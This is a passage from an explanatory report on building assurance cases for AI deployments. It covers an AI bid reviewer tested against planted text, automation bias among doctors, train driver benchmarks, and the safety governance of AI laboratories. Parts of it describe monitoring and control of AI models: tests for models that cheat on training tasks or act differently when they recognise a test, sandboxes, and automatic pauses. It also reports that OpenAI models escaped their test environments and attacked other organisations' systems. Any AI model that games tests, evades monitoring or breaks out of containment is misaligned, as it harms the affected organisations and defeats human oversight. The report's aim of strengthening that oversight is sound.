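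The evidence should come from scoring the same bids with and without planted text, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) does for scientific papers. If the office tries 300 planted bids and none gains a point, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such text works less than 1 per cent of the time, but only for the kinds of text it tried. So it would also need records showing that it scans incoming files and that the model receives the same text the reviewer sees.

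### Disputes and appeals

At the Digital Transformation Agency, staff set aside the AI's score and bring in a second person if the AI's score and the first person's differ widely, or if a case study is rated unacceptable. If the people still disagree, the chair of the evaluation decides. The AI cannot reject an application or judge value for money.

This rule protects suppliers from rejection by a machine. It does less to keep out weak suppliers, because no second person reads a case study that the AI and the first person both overrate. To show that the rule works, the office could have a second person rescore a random sample of cases where the AI and the first person agreed, without seeing the earlier scores. It should also track how often disputes arise and who turns out to be right. Chen and colleagues found that adding an AI reviewer changed how often a third review was needed, so the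 old staffing figures may no longer apply.

A losing bidder may also appeal, and the office must then show that it used the criteria it published. GAO, the American audit office that rules on bid protests, upheld a complaint in which a company alleged unstated criteria and unequal treatment. The case didn't involve AI, but a model could prompt the same complaint by rewarding something the criteria never mention. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore advises agencies to tell bidders when AI affects the outcome and to offer a human review of that part of the decision.

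For this branch, the office needs a file on each bid containing the documents, the instructions to the model, its exact version, both scores and the person's own reasons. It could test the file by asking an uninvolved official to reconstruct a decision from it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Public Interest Certificate* (2025) deals with suspending its panel tender while complaints are under investigation. An office that continues a tender during an investigation needs to show that it can still reverse a result.

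### When the model is withdrawn

OpenAI decides how long it offers GPT-4o. If it withdraws the model halfway through a tender, the office must either score the remaining bids with a different model, which could treat bidders unequally, or go back to using two people.

Two human readings of each of the 14,444 case studies make 28,888 readings. With an AI reviewer that agrees with the human 84 per cent of the time, people would need to do about 16,800. If an office reduced its staff to match and then lost the model before the round began, it would be about 12,000 readings short. A claim that the office can go back to the old process is therefore a claim that it has enough staff, which a rehearsal or a list of trained reviewers who are free to help would support.

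The contract can supply further evidence. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends planning for version control, getting suppliers to commit to openness about changes, and including rollback procedures in contracts. The office would also want a notice period for withdrawal of the model that is longer than the office's longest tender. A replacement model or a significant update to the existing one would need its own comparison with two humans.

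### What the published case justifies

Lee and colleagues conclude that the office can safely adopt the process alongside existing reviews or as a partial replacement for them, with continued monitoring. Their evidence supports the first option much better than the second. On 200 synthetic cases, a model with no training on past scores was about as consistent with a human reviewer as another human was. That is a good reason to run the model on real bids while two people still score every bid and the model's score has no effect on the result. Nobody loses a contract if the model is wrong, and the office collects the paired data that the published case lacks.

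It does not justify removing the second person, because the case has no evidence that the scores are right, that the process is fair or that it withstands a dishonest bidder. After such a trial, the office could realistically support a narrower claim: "For supplier case studies of this type, replacing the second human reviewer with this version of the model raises the rate of disagreement by no more than one percentage point and does not increase the number of known faults missed in test bids." Someone reviewing the case could check every part of this claim. The office would still have to explain in the case why a one-point increase is acceptable.

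## Can a case rely on people to catch the model's errors?

The invented hospital's case depends on the claim that doctors correct at least nine in ten of the serious errors in the drafts they approve. So far the only support for this claim is a rule that a doctor must read every draft, which doesn't show how many of the errors doctors correct. AI companies rely on similar claims, and outside reviewers have challenged Google DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that institutions should use human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in that specific situation.

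To find out what proof it needs, the hospital can break the claim into parts:

- Claim: doctors correct at least nine in ten serious errors before a letter goes out.
  - Time: doctors have enough time to compare each draft with the patient's record.
  - Information: the doctor sees the original record, not a summary by the same model.
  - Skill: the doctor knows enough about the patient's condition to recognise a mistake.
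  - Authority: the doctor can change or reject any draft without asking permission.
  - Action: doctors who have all of these do find and correct the errors.

The claim about time can be partly checked with arithmetic. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. If letters take as long to edit, 2,000 letters a week would need 150 hours of doctors' time, or about four full-time posts. A hospital that bought the assistant to save time may not have planned for this work.

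The claim about action is the hardest to support, because a doctor with time, information, skill and authority can still approve a wrong draft. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU AI Act's explicit mention of this bias. Under the Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of it, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

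### Doctors who accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

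Those scores are averages over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the results cannot show whether doctors with a fallible assistant do worse than doctors alone.

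Half of the recommendations in that trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because people who have seen a long run of good drafts expect the next one to be good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately created this expectation. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent when the rating was correct to 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The hospital can easily show that its doctors are well qualified, but even the most experienced group in this experiment misread more than half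 of the mammograms with wrong ratings.

Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, so it would show green for a mistake that all of them share.

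### When people and AI did better together

Doctors who use an AI assistant can make fewer mistakes overall and still accept some of its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

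Doctors accepted the assistant's wrong answers much more often when a source seemed to support them. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. When the doctor thought that none of the sources supported the assistant, the doctor kept the original answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support it, the doctor did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the difference. Still, a wrong dose in a draft letter may be harder to catch if the letter cites the clinic notes for it. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's, which shows that an independent first judgement is only a partial protection.

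*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each patient with AI assistance and another without it. Specialists who did not know which was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted assessments and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. This is good support for a claim that doctors make fewer such errors with the assistant than without it, but weaker support for a claim that they catch the AI's errors. The cardiologists reported that the AI had invented a significant fact in 6.5 per cent of cases, but they could report only the inventions they noticed.

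Pathologists seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the mammogram readers. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. Twelve observations, one for every ten wrong predictions, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. How often doctors catch the AI's errors evidently varies a great deal with the task and the tool, so the hospital cannot use a figure from somebody else's trial.

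### Child protection and hiring

One of the best examples of successful oversight comes from public services. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions, but were free to disagree with it.

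Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among the children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply pick the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the tool, they did not have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is indirect because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided.

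Managers choosing between job or loan applicants did much less to correct their AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with a model that ignored gender and nationality, or with a model that strongly favoured men. Participants using the model that favoured men were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

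The social workers had information about each family that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed it with colleagues. The managers had only the same few facts as the model and decided alone. This may explain much of the difference. The hospital's doctors are somewhere in between, since each works alone but has met the patient. If the hospital let a colleague who was not at the appointment approve the letters, it would lose the best reason to expect that anyone will catch an error that can't be found by checking the notes.

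### How many errors are left after review?

Suppose the hospital extends its assistant to clinics that keep brief notes, where 2 drafts in 100 contain a serious error. To test the doctors, it plants easy errors in practice drafts, such as a dose ten times too high. The doctors catch 95 per cent of them. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the number left in every 100 letters is

2 × 0.05 = 0.1

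But suppose that 30 per cent of the real errors are hard to spot, such as a missing instruction to stop a drug, and that doctors catch only half of those:

- Easy errors left: 2 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.07
- Hard errors left: 2 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.30
- Total: 0.37 in every 100 letters

At 2,000 letters a week, the hospital sends out about seven faulty letters instead of the two it predicted. The doctors catch 81.5 per cent of all serious errors, so the claim that they catch nine in ten is false, even though they passed the test by catching 95 per cent.

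A case can realistically assume that people will catch half of the hard errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians working unaided found 50.4 per cent of the important omissions in AI-written medical summaries. When software flagged likely omissions, the clinicians found 60.3 per cent themselves, and their findings and the flags together covered 79.0 per cent.

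It is less certain which errors are hardest to catch. According to *For the record*, omissions may be especially difficult because the reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The hospital should use its own letters to find out which errors are hardest to catch. It must also define a serious error before it counts any. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, found a failure in 28 to 97 per cent of sampled notes, depending on the standard applied.

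The first calculation was wrong because it treated the model's and the doctor's errors as independent, as if the drafts the model gets wrong were no harder than others for the doctor to check. Often the same thing causes both errors. For example, brief notes mislead the model and also leave the doctor little to check the draft against, and a rare drug may be unfamiliar to both. The model's mistake can also cause the doctor's, if a confidently worded draft changes what the doctor remembers of the appointment.

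A second doctor would help less than the hospital might expect. Even if the hospital knew that one doctor misses 18.5 per cent of errors on average, multiplying that rate by itself would give too low an estimate of 2 × 0.185 × 0.185, or about 0.07 errors left in 100 letters. This is because most of the errors that get past the first doctor are hard ones, and the second doctor misses half of those too. Calculating easy and hard errors separately gives about 0.15 errors left, more than twice as many. If the second doctor misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, the number stays at 0.37.

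Checking the draft with a second AI has the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when something had been left out. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions.

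### Train drivers as the standard of comparison

A case can also use people as the standard that a machine has to match. A company might justify a driverless train by comparing it with an existing system, which could be the human driver. The company would then need to know how well drivers see obstacles on the track.

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, collected the published measurements. They show how much a driver's performance depends on the object and the light:

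| Object | Source | Distance at which drivers noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | German field tests | median 400 m |
| Passenger car | German field tests | median 300 m |
| Person without a safety jacket | German field tests | median 240 m |
| Car or person at night | German field tests | median under 60 m |
| Adult-sized target | Russian field tests | mean 323 m, range 147 to 600 m |
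| Child-sized target | Russian field tests | mean 186 m, range 106 to 320 m |
| Tree on the track | Japanese accident records | median 60 m, range 50 to 130 m |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident records | median 30 m, range 7 to 100 m |

Trains need far more room than this to stop. If a train slows by one metre per second every second, it needs about 60 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 390 metres from 100 km/h and almost a kilometre from 160 km/h. A driver who notices a person 240 metres ahead and brakes instantly can stop in time only if the train is going slower than about 80 km/h.

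Drivers do not brake instantly, so Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 new measurements of reaction time from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside a straight track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The trains ran at 40, 100 and 160 km/h. At the highest speed, a train covers 800 metres in 18 seconds and travels 44 metres during each second of delay.

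The paper shows the reaction times as histograms, without averages, and neither the cleaned data nor the project's report gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. The data therefore can't be used to work out how often drivers fail to see an obstacle, only how quickly they respond to the ones they see. As a rough guide to scale, *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports mean reaction times of 4.51 and 3.68 seconds on two simulator drives, though the task was not obstacle detection. At 160 km/h, a train travels 200 metres in 4.51 seconds.

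Accident records measure the outcome more directly. Lahneche and colleagues, cited by Tagiew and Balaji, analysed two years of accidents in an unnamed European region. They found that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent interval: 16 to 40 per cent) and about 12 per cent across all conditions.

This changes the target for an automated train considerably. Thomas and Conrad point out that the simple approach of assuming a driver makes one error in a thousand hours sets a demanding standard for the machine. The accident records suggest that, in good visibility, a machine would match the driver if it avoided about 30 collisions in 100. The safe.trAIn project has proposed another target, that the system should fail on no more than 1 per cent of the occasions when a train needs it.

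These targets measure different things. A camera system could detect 99 obstacles in 100, and the train could still hit most of them if they appeared too close for it to stop. A fair comparison would test the driver and the machine on the same obstacles at the same speeds, and record the number of collisions and the speed of each impact. It would also report results for each type of obstacle separately, because a system that is better than drivers at spotting cars but worse at spotting children could match their average and still be unacceptable.

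Matching the driver may also be too low a standard. Railways protect people mainly with fences, level crossings and signals, because a driver can do little at high speed. An automated train that avoids 28 per cent of collisions keeps the risk the same only if something also takes over the driver's other work, such as sounding the horn or reporting a broken fence. A company that wants to claim its train is at least as good as a driver should aim for 40 per cent, because the true figure for drivers could be that high. ALARP could also require a cheap extra sensor, however badly human drivers perform.

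The hospital needs to know how often its own doctors make a serious error when they write letters unaided. If they make one in every 100 letters, then 0.37 per 100 with the assistant is a clear improvement. If they make one in every 1,000, the assistant has made the letters more dangerous, even with a doctor checking every draft.

### What makes the oversight claim defensible

The most direct evidence comes from errors that the hospital plants in drafts during ordinary work. These should include hard errors copied from real mistakes, and the software must stop any letter with a planted error from reaching a family doctor. Doctors should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. If it plants ten hard errors a week among 2,000 drafts, it will have 100 results after ten weeks. Suppose doctors catch 50 of them. The 95 per cent interval for their catch rate is about 40 to 60 per cent.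 If the other figures hold, between 0.31 and 0.43 errors are left in every 100 letters.

Seeded errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the hospital also needs to compare a random sample of approved letters with the full records. If the original prediction of 0.1 serious errors per 100 letters is right, the hospital should find about one in a sample of 1,000, and would find four or more only about one time in fifty.

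*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases where people agreed with the model in this way to detect rubber-stamping. It also recommends that people judge before they see the model's output, as reviewers in the tender office should. A doctor who wrote a whole letter first would gain nothing from the assistant, but could enter the diagnosis, any changes to drugs and the next appointment before the draft appears. The software could then highlight any differences between these entries and the draft.

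The claim about time needs a workload limit, such as a maximum number of letters for each doctor in a session. System logs can show whether the hospital keeps to the limit and how long each draft stays open. If a doctor approves a two-page letter after eight seconds, the doctor has not read it. The seeded errors can help set the limit, because they would show when in a session the catch rate starts to fall.

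Override rates, meaning how often doctors correct or reject drafts, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a week's 2,000 drafts contain 40 serious errors, doctors who catch 95 per cent of them make 38 serious corrections, and doctors who catch 81.5 per cent make about 33. Chance alone moves the weekly count by about six, so the hospital would not notice the difference for some time. A falling rate could also mean that the model has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The rate is more useful for finding problems with individual doctors. If a doctor approves 400 typical drafts without a single serious correction, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 500.

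A low rate of use does not prove that people check carefully either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York through audit logs and found that they used AI-drafted replies to patients only 19.4 per cent of the time. The logs show that staff felt free to ignore the drafts, but not whether they checked the ones they used.

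Finally, the doctor needs the power to stop a letter, and a manager needs the power to switch off the assistant. If doctors must explain every rejected draft but can approve one with a single click, they have an incentive to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking for reasons for both approvals and rejections. The hospital can test the manager's power with a rehearsal in which the named manager switches the assistant off on an ordinary working day, without asking anyone, and the clinics have to send that day's letters without it.

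## Can a case rely on policies and on the organisation that keeps them?

In its case, the invented hospital claims that its rules confine the assistant to routine adult letters and that no letter leaves without a doctor's approval. A copy of the rules shows only that somebody wrote them. To use a rule as evidence, the hospital has to show that staff know it and can follow it on a busy day, that someone checks that they do, and that nobody can drop the rule without the owner of the case finding out.

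The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital bans every AI tool except the approved assistant, but the assistant is slow on Monday mornings and letters are due the same day. Some doctors will then either use a banned tool or miss the deadline, and managers will notice only the missed deadline.

### Four layers under one claim

The claim "staff use the model only for approved tasks" needs support from several kinds of evidence, and each has gaps:

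| Layer | Evidence the hospital can produce | What the evidence fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | a dated policy listing the approved clinics and letters | that staff have read it and interpret it in the same way |
| Training | attendance records and test results | what people do months later, under pressure |
| Software limits | settings that open the assistant only to certain clinics | that nobody misuses it within those clinics or uses another tool |
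| Audit | a check of sampled letters against the policy | that rare misuse is absent, or anything about unrecorded use |

The phrase "routine adult letters" is ambiguous for a 17-year-old who has moved from a children's clinic to an adult one. If the policy does not say whether the phrase covers this patient, one doctor will use the assistant and another will not, and both will think they are complying. The ambiguity also affects the other layers, because the trainer may teach one reading and the engineer may program the other.

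Training records only show what people once knew. The doctors in Pakistan who were misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all taken a course on judging such output.

Software limits are stronger than policies because they do not depend on anyone remembering them. The hospital can block every account in the children's clinics. But the software may not recognise that a doctor in an adult clinic has pasted in notes about a patient's daughter. A blocked doctor may also use a public chatbot on a phone, and the hospital's logs would then show no violations.

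An audit can find the pasted notes. If the hospital checks 300 random letters and finds no unapproved use, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of letters break the rule. With 2,000 letters a week, up to 20 could still break it. The audit covers only letters that the assistant recorded, so the hospital needs other evidence about the phones, such as an anonymous survey asking staff which tools they used last week.

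The case should therefore list the ways someone could break the rule and name the layer that would catch each one. For the public chatbot, there is no such layer.

### How practice drifts away from the rule

Safety scientists distinguish work as imagined by the people who write procedures from work as done. For example, intensive care nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription. This breaks the written procedure, but in an emergency it may be better for the patient. A difference between rule and practice is therefore a reason to investigate, and the fault may lie in the rule.

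The difference also tends to grow. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how managers push for lower costs while workers look for easier ways to do the job, so that work moves gradually towards the limit of what is safe. Nobody can see exactly where that limit is. AIN's *Margin Is Aviation's Missing Safety Metric, Safety Expert Tells Standdown* (2026) reports a similar warning to business aviation crews that pressure for efficiency reduces their safety margin without their noticing.

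Scott Snook, an American army officer and scholar, called the process "practical drift" in his study of a 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Units had adapted the rules to suit their own work. Each adaptation made sense locally, but the units still assumed that everyone else was following the original rules.

In the hospital, drift could start with the time doctors spend on each draft. If they take 4.5 minutes at first and become 2 per cent faster every week, the weekly change is at most about five seconds, but after a year they would take 4.5 × 0.98⁵², or about 1.6 minutes. A manager who compares each week with the last would see nothing unusual, so the hospital has to compare each month with the first one. Some of the gain may come from skill, and the hospital could judge how much by checking whether doctors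 still catch the errors it plants in drafts.

Stricter enforcement does not always help. Aerossurance's *Culpable Culture of Compliance?* (2016) discusses an Australian investigation into the death of a bosun, a senior deckhand, from the bulk carrier *Cape Splendor* in 2014. He went down the ship's accommodation ladder to fish during his lunch break and fell into the sea. The investigators questioned whether emphasising compliance without thinking about risk could create a culture that undermines safety. Few companies write a procedure for fishing at lunchtime, and people who have learned only to follow procedures may not judge such a risk for themselves.

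An audit that reports 100 per cent compliance can therefore hide a problem. The hospital would learn more by watching doctors approve letters and asking them which rules they find hard to follow. If half the doctors break the same rule, managers should examine the rule and the workload before ordering more training.

### When an AI laboratory is the institution

AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, often before anyone outside the company can use them. Their staff therefore face the same question as the hospital's staff, but with more powerful models and fewer outside checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out numbered claims, much as an assurance case does. One claim concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For the kinds of misalignment this claim covers, Anthropic argues that its own use of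 its models is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than its customers' use is. The report describes safeguards for internal use, including monitoring, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases for an even earlier stage. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

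The technical part of the guidelines covers training, containment and monitoring. According to an article on a Chinese financial news site by 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI wants staff and software to search the training data for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and to track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Engineers should keep records of everything the model does in a form that nobody can alter. Four measures in the guidelines bear directly on whether a case can rely on the organisation:

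- Dissenting report: another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk, and those running the training must respond.
- Vetoes: senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each stop a run alone.
- Personal accountability: the senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance review.
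- Automatic pause: if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training stops.

The Nimrod safety case had no such dissenter. But OpenAI's dissenter is on the same team as the people whose work is under review, and may depend on them for the next project. A reviewer of the case should ask how many dissenting reports have changed a plan. If none has, either every plan was sound or the reports are a formality.

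Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run. If three reviewers each have an even chance of recognising a dangerous run and judge independently, they will stop seven dangerous runs in eight when any one of them can veto, but only half when two must agree. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so their mistakes will often coincide. If all three always reach the same judgement, the vetoes add nothing and they will still stop only half. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's safety policies, argues that a veto for engineers would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, since they could advise against it but not stop it. It also says that a safeguard in the policy "works if you mean it, easy to ignore if you don't".

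A leader held accountable through a performance review will want to avoid an incident, but the same review probably also rewards finishing the model on time. A duty holder in British military flying has more protection, because the ordinary chain of command is not allowed to try to influence the duty holder's safety decisions.

The automatic pause is the clearest improvement. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI escalated likely violations of critical security boundaries to teams that were "expected to pause" the affected work. Somebody had to notice the alert, decide and act. Under the September guidelines, the run stops if nobody reacts. The pause still has a gap, because a tired engineer can click to acknowledge an alert without investigating it. A case that relies on the pause should include evidence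 of what people do after they acknowledge an alert.

Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice in September. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Warnings, dismissals and the company's replies

One day after the guidelines appeared, the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported on emails in which two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations'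 systems.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, in Chinese, as replying that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that the company had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve faster.

The warnings came before the guidelines, so they are not evidence that the guidelines fail, but they do show that a reporting channel is weak evidence by itself. Researchers distinguish "safety voice", the act of raising a concern, from "safety listening", the way others respond to it. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* examines the second in aviation. The two employees spoke up, so a claim that staff can raise concerns would have been true. But a safety case needs to show that a serious concern changes the plan, or gets a reasoned answer, before the work goes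 on. Under the new guidelines, a dissenter could have put the same objection in writing, and the training team would have had to respond. The reviewers would have decided whether "we have a release date" counted as a response.

A few days later OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its programme on safety cases. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that the way the dismissals were handled had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

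OpenAI rejected this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

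An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right, but the disagreement matters for a safety case because the two sides differ over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues say that during one investigation the company was developing its policies "in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Dated copies of the policy and records of who received them would settle much of this disagreement. The hospital needs the same records for its rule about letters.

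Wang's account of her dismissal also concerns a limit in software. The company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied these details. If they are right, an audit of permissions might have caught that she still had access she no longer needed.

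Even if every dismissal was justified, colleagues who don't know the reasons may become more cautious about raising concerns, and their silence would be hard to tell from an absence of problems. A company that relies on staff to report concerns needs to check that they still do, for example by repeating an anonymous survey and comparing the number of reports before and after the dismissals. A sharp fall should count as a defeater until the company can explain it.

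David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he attributes the trouble to the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next, rather than to a missing rule. He wants laboratories to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's opinion carries weight because he wrote the reports, but it is one person's judgement. A reviewer can partly check his remedy by asking which mistakes would get past every backup.

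### Will the policy last?

An organisation can follow its policy and then change it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with a commitment to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. A safety case from 2025 that relied on the commitment would have lost part of its support, although the models had not changed.

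Competitive pressure is a particular problem for this kind of evidence. A commitment to pause matters most when a pause would be expensive, which is also when the company has most reason to abandon the commitment. A record of keeping it in easier times is little evidence of what the company will do then.

Smaller changes also matter, because a case that cites "the policy" without a version number could refer to any of several texts. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The August risk report records changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

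Anthropic makes the changes easy to see by publishing each version with the edits marked. It also has a policy for reporting breaches and protecting those who report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a public archive of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, a method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse, had a target date of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October 2026. Such records stop a commitment from disappearing unnoticed, but the company can still withdraw it openly.

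Law can make it harder for a company to withdraw its safety policy. Twenty companies promised in or after May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and 12 had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires the largest developers to publish such a policy, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian law and the EU's AI Act. Its processes cover the models OpenAI has released but only some of the company's internal use of models, so an assurance case about internal use still rests largely on voluntary rules.

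A written commitment is also an imperfect guide to what a company will do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nine months after dropping its unilateral commitments, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The pause is evidence that Anthropic was willing. A case that relied on the pause would also have to state what would end it and who could make that decision.

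The hospital's approval rule will come under pressure too, perhaps in a winter when letters pile up and a manager suggests that doctors check only every second draft. Its case could include a separate argument that the rule will last:

- Claim: the approval rule stays in force for as long as the hospital uses the assistant.
  - Version: the case cites a numbered policy, and any new version reopens the case.
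  - Authority: only the clinical safety officer can change the rule, and must give written reasons.
  - Notice: the owner of the case learns of a proposed change at least 30 days before it takes effect.
  - Pressure: the hospital has enough spare staff to write letters by hand for two weeks, so a backlog does not force it to relax the rule.

The last of these is the least like a policy and may be the most useful, because it removes a reason for breaking the rule.

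### How much should evidence about the organisation count?

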